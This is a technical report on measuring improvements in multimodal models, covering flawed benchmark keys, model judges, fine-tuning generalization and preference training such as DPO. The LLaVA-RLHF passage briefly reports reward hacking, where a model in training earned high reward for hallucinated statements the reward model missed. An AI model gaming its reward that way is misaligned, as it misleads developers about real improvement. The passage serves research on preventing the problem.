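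About half of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks had wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate audit that found 25 flawed tasks. With those removed, the share of tasks an agent completed in all five attempts, averaged across 13 agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

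The average pass rate nearly doubled because the 25 flawed tasks had contributed almost no successes. The agents passed an average of 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the 25 that remained. The flawed tasks had so few successes partly because Kirgis and colleagues started their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, which made flawed tasks that agents passed harder to find.

Wrong answer keys distort some measures of reliability more than others. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 clean tasks, calibration improved most noticeably on the clean tasks, because a wrong key makes a confident right answer look like overconfidence. Consistency and robustness didn't improve reliably. This is less surprising for consistency, since repeated failure counts as consistent even if the key is wrong.

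Vendrow and colleagues looked for the same problem in samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected the key or removed the question where needed. The only image benchmark was VQA v2.0, which asks about photographs. They removed 352 of its 600 sampled questions, including one that asked whether a baby was wearing socks, which was impossible to tell from the picture. On the remaining 248, leading models of January 2025 still made between 6 mistakes (one version of GPT-4o) and 29 (GPT-4o mini).

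For the other 14 benchmarks, the team could compare errors before and after cleaning. In eight of them, flawed questions had caused more than half of the apparent errors. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, cleaning reduced the average model's errors from 18.8 on 300 questions to 4.3 on 273. On Winograd, a test of what pronouns refer to, flawed questions caused only 10% of the errors. A developer therefore can't attribute the last few errors on a saturated benchmark to bad labels without checking them. The cleaned scores may still be slightly too high, because the team didn't inspect questions on which every model agreed with a wrong answer key.

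Checking a gain takes less work than cleaning a whole benchmark, because correcting the key changes both scores equally wherever the models gave the same answer. In the example, both models were right on 880 questions, so the tester needs to inspect at most the other 120. These are the 50 that only one model got right and the 70 that both got wrong, where the key may be mistaken and one of two different answers may be correct. The person checking shouldn't know which model gave which answer. Inspecting these questions corrects the gain but not the two accuracy figures, which would require checking the whole key.

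### A faulty model judge

Open-ended answers have no simple answer key, so testers often use a model as the judge. To validate the judge, people grade a sample of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them or seeing the judge's verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues advise including enough answers from each verdict class and excluding any used to write the judge's instructions.

Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, the judge for KnowHal's misleading questions, agreed with people on 283 of 300 answers, or 94.3%. At that rate, the judge would make 57 errors in 1,000 answers, more than the 50 answers that changed in the example. All 300 answers also came from one model, Doubao-Seed-2-Mini, so the check doesn't show that the judge is equally accurate on other models' answers.

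Agreement also looks high when failures are rare. If 5% of answers contain a hallucination, a judge that never reports one agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring chance-level agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, so that judge would score 0.

Ahmed and colleagues used a more informative procedure for their mirage judge. Two people labelled 420 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model had produced each response, and a third settled disagreements. Kappa was 0.63. The judge found 95.7% of the mirage answers, but about 40% of its mirage verdicts were false alarms. Even so, the five model versions checked ranked in the same order under the human labels as under the judge's.

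An error-prone judge can still measure a gain if the tester knows its error rates. Suppose it catches 96% of hallucinations and wrongly reports one in 10% of sound answers. If the true rate falls from 40% to 20%, the judge reports a fall from 44.4% to 27.2%. The tester can recover the true rates with

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (share caught − false alarm rate).

This works only if the tester uses the right error rates for each model. Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, and a judge may treat short, plain answers more leniently. If the false alarm rate fell from 10% to 5% for the new model while the true rate stayed at 40%, the reported rate would drop by three points even though the model had not improved. The human sample should include enough answers from both models to measure the judge's errors on each. Because that sample is limited, the final interval should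 include its uncertainty.

### What a report of a gain must contain

- The exact models compared, their settings and the definition of a failure
- The number of questions and the number of separate images, with how the tester chose them
- The number of answers fixed and broken, with a paired 95% interval that groups questions by image
- The score of every training run, the number of versions tried and how the developer chose among them
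- The result of checking the answer key, at least wherever the two models' answers differ
- The judge's error rates on each model, measured against blinded human labels
- For a claim that failures are rare, the number of independent trials and the conditions they covered

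## Supervised fine-tuning: how far its gains carry to other inputs

A gain that passes every statistical check has still been shown only for inputs like those in the test. Users will send other photographs and ask other questions, so a developer also needs to know how much of the gain remains on those. Researchers have studied this most closely for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given target answers.

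### What the training rewards

For each example, supervised fine-tuning minimises

loss = −log p(y₁ | V, Q) − log p(y₂ | V, Q, y₁) − …

where V is the image, Q is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the target answer. Suppose the target answer to "What colour is the plate?" is "white". If the model gives "white" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is only 0.11. The model can get there by reading the colour from the image, or by learning that "white" is the usual answer to questions about colour. The loss is the same either way.

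Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, showed how much older models relied on such shortcuts. They re-split VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, so that the usual answers in the training part were unusual in the test part, and called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". A model that saw only the questions scored 43.0% on the original split and 16.0% on the new one. MCB, which also saw the images and had won a 2016 competition on such questions, fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

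The developer also chooses which weights to train, and this choice strongly affects what the model loses in fine-tuning. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists five options: the projector alone, small adapters, the language model, the image encoder, or all the weights.

### How fine-tuning can disturb earlier features

The best-known argument that fine-tuning makes a model worse on shifted inputs comes from work on image classifiers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer. Across ten pairs of data sets, full fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar images (85% against 83%) but less accurate on shifted ones (59% against 66%).

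A tiny network shows the mechanism. It computes a feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, from two inputs and multiplies it by v to get its output. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Earlier training has left b₁ and b₂ at 1, and v also starts at 1. In all the fine-tuning examples, x₂ is zero.

Linear probing changes only v, which rises to 2, and the network is then correct on every input. Full fine-tuning changes both v and b₁. With very small steps, it stops when both reach about 1.41, because their product is then about 2. It never changes b₂, because x₂ is zero in every training example. The network is correct on all the training examples, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 1.41 instead of 2.

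Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion and prove that it happens in simple two-layer networks. They propose running linear probing first and then full fine-tuning, so that the last layer is already good when the others start to change. This beat full fine-tuning alone by 1% on familiar images and 10% on shifted ones. The harm depended on good features and a large shift. Otherwise, full fine-tuning could beat linear probing on shifted images too.

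Their classifiers also needed a new, untrained last layer. A large multimodal model keeps its original output layer and still predicts the next token, so the argument applies to it less directly.

### One model on nine shifted data sets

Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, studied how far fine-tuning gains carry to other inputs using PaliGemma-3B, a Google model with 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on the 443,752 training questions of VQAv2, using LoRA adapters on its attention weights. They tested it on VQAv2's validation questions and, without further training, on nine other data sets. Ten people had answered each question, and the model's answer earns a third of a mark for each person who gave the same answer, up to one mark.

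| Data set | What is different | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 validation | Nothing | 54.4% | 86.3% | 31.9 |
| IV-VQA | An irrelevant object is missing from the picture | 64.0% | 94.4% | 30.5 |
| CV-VQA | A relevant object is missing, which changes the answer | 44.7% | 69.4% | 24.6 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | The wording | 50.1% | 78.9% | 28.8 |
| VQA-CP | The mix of answers | 54.3% | 86.2% | 31.9 |
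| VQA-CE | Common shortcuts give the wrong answer | 30.7% | 71.7% | 41.1 |
| AdVQA | People wrote the questions to defeat a model | 30.5% | 49.8% | 19.4 |
| TextVQA | The model must read text in the picture | 14.9% | 42.1% | 27.2 |
| OK-VQA | The model needs outside knowledge | 28.6% | 48.3% | 19.7 |
| VizWiz | Users' own photographs, often of poor quality | 16.8% | 22.9% | 6.1 |

Huang and colleagues class the last three as far shifts because both the pictures and the questions come from other sources. They class the six above them as near shifts. The average gain was 29.4 points on near shifts and 17.7 on far ones.

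These averages overstate how well fine-tuning worked on far shifts, because the original model had so much room to improve there. On familiar questions, fine-tuning recovered 70% of the marks the original model had lost, compared with 54% on near shifts and 22% on far shifts. On VizWiz it recovered 7%, and the fine-tuned model still lost more than three quarters of the available marks.

VizWiz is probably the most informative row for anyone whose images differ from the training set. The team measured how far each data set lies from the training data with the Mahalanobis distance,

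distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where z is the model's internal representation of an input, μ is the average over the training set and Σ describes how the training set spreads around that average. Accuracy fell as the distance grew, with a correlation of −0.78 for image and question together. But the images alone hardly differed from the training images, except in VizWiz. Most of the other data sets test new questions about familiar kinds of photograph, so they say little about a move to X-rays or gas meters.

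Huang and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in the model's attention. In the fine-tuned model, question tokens attended to each other 1.90 times as much as to the image on familiar inputs, and 1.42 times as much on shifted ones. The team suggests that the model relies on shortcuts in the text when the input is familiar. The ratio fell by a similar amount in the original model, from 2.37 to 1.93, so fine-tuning can't be the whole cause. The amount of attention an image receives is also weak evidence of how much it affects the answer.

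Plain fine-tuning did not lower accuracy on any of the nine shifted data sets, and it beat linear probing on all of them. This main result goes against expectations from earlier work on image classifiers. Huang and colleagues think the reason may be that PaliGemma keeps the same structure and training objective throughout.

### Methods meant to preserve robustness

The team compared plain fine-tuning with several methods designed to keep the model close to its starting point. Here, θ₀ denotes the original weights and θ the fine-tuned ones.

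Weight averaging, or WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the model normally and then mixes the two sets of weights:

new weights = α × θ + (1 − α) × θ₀

The team set α to 0.5, which puts the new weights halfway between the two.

A constrained method instead limits how far each layer may move. If the distance from θ₀ to θ exceeds a limit γ, the method shrinks the change until it fits:

new weights = θ₀ + (θ − θ₀) ÷ max(1, distance ÷ γ)

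A layer that has moved 5 units under a limit of 2 would keep only 40% of its change. FTP (fast trainable projection) learns the limit for each layer during training. SPD (selective projection decay) applies the shrinking only to some layers. At each step it calculates

c = −gᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where g is the gradient, so −g is the direction in which the next step would reduce the loss. A positive c means that the layer would continue the way it has been going, and SPD leaves it alone. A negative c means that the next step would partly undo the earlier ones, and SPD pulls the layer back.

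| Method | Familiar | Near shifts | Far shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4% | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.3% | 75.1% | 37.8% |
| Linear probing only | 78.2% | 67.4% | 30.2% |
| Linear probing first | 86.0% | 73.4% | 31.2% |
| Weight averaging | 71.4% | 63.3% | 33.9% |
| FTP | 81.8% | 72.3% | 42.0% |
| SPD | 87.4% | 75.9% | 38.9% |

Weight averaging did worse than plain fine-tuning on every data set. It can help when the original model is better at something, as it was in image classification. Here the original was worse at everything, so moving the weights halfway back to it lost much of the gain. Linear probing before fine-tuning also didn't help, and it lowered the score on far shifts by 6.5 points. One likely reason is that linear probing is meant to train a new output layer, and PaliGemma's was already trained.

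FTP scored 4.2 points higher than plain fine-tuning on far shifts but 4.5 points lower on familiar questions. SPD was about one point ahead everywhere. The team doesn't report how much scores vary across training seeds, so a lead that small could be due to chance.

Constraints mattered more when the team trained all of PaliGemma's weights on a tenth of the data. Plain fine-tuning then gained 41.4 points on familiar questions but only 15.0 on near shifts and 6.5 on far ones. FTP gained 18.6 points on near shifts and 12.5 on far ones, and SPD did about as well. The familiar score in this experiment is suspicious, though, because it reached 95.8%, well above the 86.3% from the run with ten times the data. Some validation questions could have got into the training sample, which would exaggerate the difference between familiar and shifted inputs.

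Fine-tuning can also make a model worse on shifted inputs. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned PaliGemma on GQA, a different set of questions about photographs, and tested it on VQAv2 and its variants. Plain fine-tuning still raised the averages, by 11.4 points on the near-shift sets and 3.3 on the far ones. Only two methods lowered them, and people recommend both for robustness. Linear probing lowered the averages by 6.1 points on the near-shift sets and 5.7 on the far ones, and linear probing followed by fine-tuning lowered them by 1.8 and 5.2.

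### How much of the gain is answer format

VQAv2 scoring compares the model's words with short human answers, so a model that replies "The plate appears to be white" may score zero where "white" would get full marks. This badly distorts a before-and-after comparison if the original model never learned to answer in one or two words.

Huang and colleagues' results for LLaVA-7B show how large the effect can be. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 3.3% on VQAv2, 3.4% on near shifts and 0.7% on far ones. A model that can hold a conversation about a photograph should be able to answer more than 3% of simple questions, so most of the answers marked wrong were presumably in the wrong form. After fine-tuning, it scored 72.5% on VQAv2, but this 69-point gain is a poor measure of how much better it reads images.

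PaliGemma started at 54.4%, so format can't account for as much of its gain. But training only the last layer, which doesn't change how the model processes the image, produced 23.8 of the 31.9 points gained on familiar questions and 21.7 of the 29.4 on near shifts. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing words differently, which includes using the right format and giving answers that are common in VQAv2. On far shifts, training the last layer accounted for only 10.1 of the 17.7 points.

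A developer can estimate how much of the gain comes from learning the answer format by including a few sample questions with short answers in the original model's prompt, or by having people grade answers by meaning. The paper does neither, so its 31.9-point gain is an upper limit on the improvement that came from learning about photographs.

The rise in accuracy on VQA-CE from 30.7% to 71.7% is some evidence that the model learned more than common shortcuts, because those shortcuts fail on VQA-CE's questions.

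### A shifted test that overlaps the training data

The VQA-CP row needs more caution because Huang and colleagues trained on VQAv2's training set, which contains some of the VQA-CP test questions. Agrawal and colleagues made VQA-CP by merging VQAv2's training and validation questions, then dividing them into about 438,000 for training and 220,000 for testing. The test set's mix of answers is unfamiliar only to a model trained on VQA-CP's own training set. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) warns that VQA-CP's training set also shares questions with VQAv2's validation set, so researchers have to retrain a model before testing it there.

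The VQA-CP test set has 219,928 questions and VQAv2's validation set has 214,354, so the test set must overlap with VQAv2's training set by at least 5,574 questions. If VQA-CP drew its test questions from the VQAv2 training and validation sets in proportion to their sizes, the overlap would be about 148,000 questions, or two thirds of the test set.

The overlap probably didn't inflate the VQA-CP result. Memorised answers would have pushed the VQA-CP score above the validation score, but the two were almost identical both before fine-tuning (54.3% and 54.4%) and after it (86.2% and 86.3%). The overlap does mean that VQA-CP was hardly a shift for this model. Excluding it lowers the average gain on near shifts from 29.4 to 28.9 points, which doesn't change the conclusion.

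VQA-CE has a milder version of the problem. All of its 63,298 questions come from the validation set, which the team also used to choose the best version of each model.

### Forgetting other skills

All these data sets contain short questions about pictures. Fine-tuning on one task can also damage skills that the training never touched. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, taught models five skills one after another: naming bird species, counting, answering medical questions, reading text and telling the time. After each, they checked eight general benchmarks. The results for LLaVA-OneVision, averaged over three orders of the skills, depended heavily on which weights they trained:

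| Weights trained | New skills | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Attention weights only | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Part of the feed-forward network | +30.5 | −2.1 |

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward network, which transforms the information at each token. In the last row, the team trained the feed-forward matrices that detect patterns but froze the one that writes the results back into the model. Similar trends appeared in LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL.

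The model retained some of the abilities it appeared to have lost. Its general scores dropped sharply after training on the counting task, then partly recovered when it learned its next skill, without any retraining on the general tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that training the feed-forward network to count made the model more likely to produce numbers when describing a picture, and that general scores fell as this bias grew. They conclude that much of the loss is a shift in which words the model tends to produce.

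*Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that both read and generate images. After learning to write captions, a model called Chameleon fell from 37.6% to 20.7% on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, but it scored 63.4% by the end of the task sequence. Janus-Pro, another such model, also recovered on MMBench, but its score on the university-level test MMMU fell from 24.9% to 15.7%. Developers therefore can't assume that lost accuracy will return.

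Attention-only training may also help explain why PaliGemma did so well on shifted data. Huang and colleagues put adapters only on the attention weights in their main experiment. The run that changed every weight had much smaller gains on shifted data, though it also used less training data.

Even if one round of fine-tuning does no harm, later rounds may. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Janus-Pro-7B on tasks it was bad at, including Welsh. One run cut perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to real text, by 76% on unseen Welsh and did no damage on four public benchmarks. After three runs in a row, the model had lost what it learned one run earlier, and its perplexity on general text was 10 to 100 times that of the original model. A developer who updates a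 model every few months should therefore repeat the general tests after every update.

### New facts and hallucination

Fine-tuning data often contains facts that the model doesn't know, such as the names of a company's products. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how training on such facts affects PaLM 2-S, a text-only Google model. They asked it each factual question many times, with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and sorted the facts by how often it answered correctly. They classed the 36% that it never got right as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

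The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once it had learned them, it did worse on test questions about other facts. A simple equation fitted the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known facts the model now answers correctly, divided by the size of the whole data set, and U is the same for unknown facts. Suppose half the data set is unknown. Early in training, the model may have learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the unknown half. K is then 0.45, U is 0.05, and accuracy is 39.8%. Once the model has learned both halves completely, K and U are both 0.5, and accuracy falls to 36.4%.

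Stopping early therefore avoids most of the harm, and so does removing the unknown facts. Even a model trained on unknown facts alone scored 95.6% on test facts that the original model had reliably known if training stopped early, compared with 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Training only on the facts the original model knew best gave 40.5% over the whole test, lower than the 43.6% from training on facts it got right some of the time.

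*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two of several proposed explanations for the harm. A model may respond to any unfamiliar input by imitating the answers it learned for unfamiliar training questions, or it may start producing newly learned names in contexts where they don't belong.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that new facts interfere with similar old ones. They taught models invented facts about made-up places. When the places had names like those of real cities, the models began to make mistakes about real cities, and made more as the number of new facts grew. When the names were random codes, a million new facts did almost no damage. This counts against the idea that the model simply runs out of room to store facts.

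Their main experiment repeated the 2024 design with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward networks only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights preserved the model's knowledge of old facts, much as it preserved general skills in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. Developers who need the new facts can use self-distillation, which adds a penalty to the loss when the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen earlier copy. With this penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it, and its accuracy on old facts ended about 2 points below its peak instead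 of 15.

The effect was smaller with ordinary training data. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set, accuracy on old facts was 7.4 points below the highest level in any run, but only 2.6 points below its starting level. With self-distillation, it ended 3.1 points above its starting level. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites other studies that found more hallucination after training on unknown facts, both in long answers and in instruction data.

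These experiments used text-only models that answered from memory, so they can't show how often a multimodal model will misread an image after learning new facts. The risk is clearest for answers that combine reading an image with recalling facts, such as a report that identifies a rash from a photograph and then recommends a drug.

### What the medical comparison can show

People most often cite evidence that specialised training backfires in medicine. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general models with four specialised medical ones. The median share of answers without hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones.

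*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) attributes this gap to specialisation, suggesting that narrow clinical data gives a model strong expectations and makes it worse at judging its own uncertainty. As support, it notes that general and medical models scored about the same on general performance (85.2% and 88.7%). It also reports a p-value below 0.001 for the gap, although a two-sided rank test of seven models against four can't produce a value below 0.006.

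The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical fine-tuning, because the medical models weren't built from the general models they were compared with. The study compared systems such as OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini with Med-Alpaca and Meditron, which developers built from older open models. The groups differ in size, age, original training data and the effort spent on reducing hallucination. Med-Alpaca might hallucinate less than the model it came from and still do far worse than Gemini. The comparison is still useful to a hospital choosing among finished products, which has no reason to assume that a medical label means fewer hallucinations.

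*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) compares models of equal size on medical images. LLaVA-1.5 beat LLaVA-Med at 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-VL beat MedGemma at 4 billion, on all five kinds of image. The paired models still differ in other ways, since Qwen3-VL and MedGemma come from different companies and LLaVA-Med did not start from LLaVA-1.5. Ahmed and colleagues' experiment with missing images is better evidence of harm from ordinary fine-tuning, because they tested the same Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after fine-tuning.

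### Does reinforcement learning carry further?

If supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own answers, might teach something more general. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. One was a card game in which the model sees four cards and must combine their values to make 24. The other was finding a route through city streets from photographs and written directions.

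The tests changed either the rules or the images used in training. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, and the rule test counted them as 11, 12 and 13. The image test used red suits after training on black ones. In the street task, the rule test replaced compass directions with "left" and "right", and the image test used other cities after training in New York. Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned model and used equal computing power.

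| Task and change | Start | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Cards, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Streets, new commands | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Streets, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse in all four cases, whereas it improved PaliGemma, but the tasks are very different. Huang and colleagues' shifted questions still called for the same kind of short answer. In the navigation task, a model that has learned to reply "northeast" fails almost completely when the only valid commands are "left" and "right". This change in commands explains the 2.5% better than a loss of navigation skill would, but it doesn't explain the results with new colours and cities, where the rules stayed the same. In the card game, supervised training also made the model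 worse at recognising the cards, while reinforcement learning made it better.

Chu and colleagues report several limits to their findings. Reinforcement learning failed when they skipped the initial supervised stage in the text version of the card game, because the untuned model gave rambling answers that earned no useful reward. It also couldn't repair a model that had already had too much supervised training. Supervised fine-tuning did poorly on the picture version of the card game even under the original rules, and ten more attempts with other settings didn't fix it, so the comparison on that version may reflect a failed training run.

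The reinforcement learning setup also let the model try again after feedback from a checker on whether its answer was right. In the text version of the card game, training with ten such rounds raised accuracy under the new rule by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points for training with one round.

*Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* (2025) supports Chu and colleagues' findings on a more ordinary task, math problems with pictures. Two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters did better after reinforcement learning than after supervised training on textbook solutions. Supervised training sometimes made them do worse than the original models on problems that differed from the training data.

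Several replies argue that such comparisons test supervised fine-tuning under inadequate training conditions. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning generalizes as well as reinforcement learning, or better, when the training data is suitable. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticizes the earlier studies for short training, solutions of uneven quality and weak starting models. It also distinguishes between keeping old abilities and gaining new ones that transfer, since a method can do one well and the other poorly.

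In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of data by training Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, on mathematics problems and measuring its performance on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. However, it used eight attempted solutions per problem, while supervised fine-tuning usually gets one in such comparisons.

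Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, matched reinforcement learning on mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. It came close on those tasks when trained on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced. It matched reinforcement learning once the team added the failed attempts, bringing the total to 138,000, perhaps because a wrong solution can still contain many sound steps. The best mixture did better than reinforcement learning.

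That mixture took 90% of its solutions from the reinforcement-trained model, so it doesn't show that a developer could have skipped reinforcement learning. Answer format also seems to have affected the scores. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the original model scored 9.2%, the reinforcement-trained one 45.7%, and one of the supervised models 1.1%. Random guessing would give about 10%, so 1.1% suggests that the scoring program couldn't find an answer in most of that model's output. MMLU-Pro accounted for about three of the ten points that reinforcement learning gained on the twelve tasks.

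Hou and colleagues' result weakens the general claim that supervised fine-tuning only memorises, but it doesn't overturn the results with images. *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* gave both methods the same number of passes through the problems, but not necessarily the same number of solutions. A fair test on images would match the number of solutions, mark the answers by meaning, and report accuracy on new colours, cities or cameras separately from accuracy under new rules. The two should be separate because a user with a new phone needs the model to handle images from a new camera, but may never need it to follow new rules.

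## Preference and reinforcement training against hallucination

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model only answers to copy. If the target answer describes a cup on a table, the training doesn't single out as an error the fork that the model would have invented. Preference training can, because it pairs a better answer with a worse one. But the model can learn any difference between the two answers, including ones unrelated to the image.

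### Where the pairs come from

In 2023, Sun and colleagues built LLaVA-RLHF, the first system of this kind for images. They paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons of two answers to the same question. Annotators chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only to break a tie. The team trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

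In early trials, the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, so the model being trained could receive a high reward for a false statement, a problem called reward hacking. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model facts about each image, such as five human-written captions. They also penalised long answers, because training made answers longer and longer answers contained more hallucinations. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates conversation, description and reasoning, the smaller model's score rose from 86.3 to 94.1. LLaVA-Bench measures general helpfulness, so this gain is only weak evidence of less hallucination.

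When people choose between two long answers, their choice doesn't show which parts of each answer are right. One answer may get the number of people right and the time on the clock wrong, while the other does the reverse. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct the wrong parts instead. They collected corrections to about 1,400 answers from a model called Muffin, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrections per answer. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%. The original and corrected answers are otherwise the same, so the model has little to learn from differences in style. The training loss gives the corrected words extra weight.

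The paper's headline result, a 34.8% reduction in hallucination, is the relative drop in answers with errors about objects, from 33.6% to 21.9% of the 146 answers that people checked. The share of answers with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, compared with 72.6% for LLaVA-RLHF. The corrections caused only part of the improvement, because the team also stopped cropping the training images and trained the model on VQAv2, which Yu and colleagues report significantly reduces hallucination on its own.

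Models can replace the annotators. In *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) first have an open model write a detailed caption for each image. A text-only model then sorts the claims in several answers from the model in training by whether they are consistent with the caption. It writes the preferred answer from the consistent claims and the rejected answer from the inconsistent ones. This is cheap, but any mistake in the caption ends up in the preference pair. Other developers keep the answer fixed and pair the original image with one they have cropped, edited or substituted.

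### Deriving the DPO loss

LLaVA-RLHF needed a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning stage. DPO gets rid of both with some algebra.

Suppose every answer A to a question Q about an image V has a reward r. Reinforcement learning looks for the model p with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for differing from the frozen starting model p₀. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model is then

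p(A | V, Q) = p₀(A | V, Q) × e^(r ÷ β) ÷ Z(V, Q),

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers each start at 50%, β is 1 and their rewards are 1 and 0, the best model gives them 73% and 27%.

Rearranging the equation gives the reward in terms of the two models:

r = β × log(p ÷ p₀) + β × log Z(V, Q)

The usual model of human choice says that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r for A − r for B), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). Both answers respond to the same image and question, so they share the same Z, and it cancels in the subtraction. This matters because Z is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can calculate it. Write change(A, V) for log(p ÷ p₀), which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The DPO loss is then

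loss = −log σ(β × [change(preferred, V) − change(rejected, V)]).

At the start of training, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. The loss is also 0.63 if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, because the ratio between them again grows fourfold. DPO can therefore make preferred answers less likely, as long as the probability of rejected ones falls by a larger factor.

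### Training with the images removed

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) exposed a second gap in the loss with a simple control. They trained Bunny-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a collection of answers written by 12 models, then repeated the training without the images. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

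The image V appears in every term of the loss, but it is the same for both answers. If the rejected answers mention forks more often than the preferred ones do, the model can lower the loss by mentioning forks less, whatever the image shows. It can exploit a difference in length or tone in the same way. The image is useful only when the text alone can't distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one.

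The result is weaker than it first appears because ordinary DPO had so little effect, and two runs that change almost nothing will naturally score alike. Ordinary DPO raised Bunny's average rating from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6 and lowered its hallucination rate from 58% to 56%, or about two of the 96 questions. Still, a developer who gets a large gain from preference training can easily run the same control, repeating the training without the images to see how much of the gain remains.

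### An image comparison and an anchor

Wang and colleagues repaired the loss by adding two terms, and called the result mDPO. The first keeps the preferred answer and compares two images, the original V and a damaged version V′:

image loss = −log σ(β × [change(preferred, V) − change(preferred, V′)])

Both sides of the comparison have the same question and answer, so a model that ignores the image can't reduce this loss term below 0.69. The damaged image is a random crop of up to 20% of the original. Unrelated photographs worked less well, presumably because they are too easy to tell apart from the original.

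The second term is a reward anchor:

anchor loss = −log σ(β × change(preferred, V))

This term falls only if the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was at the start. In the example above, the term is 0.66 when the preferred answer's probability doubles and 0.73 when it halves, whereas the DPO loss is the same in both cases.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER, object coverage |
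|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, original | 58% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| with DPO | 56% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| with mDPO | 42% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 57% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| with DPO | 65% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| with mDPO | 54% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

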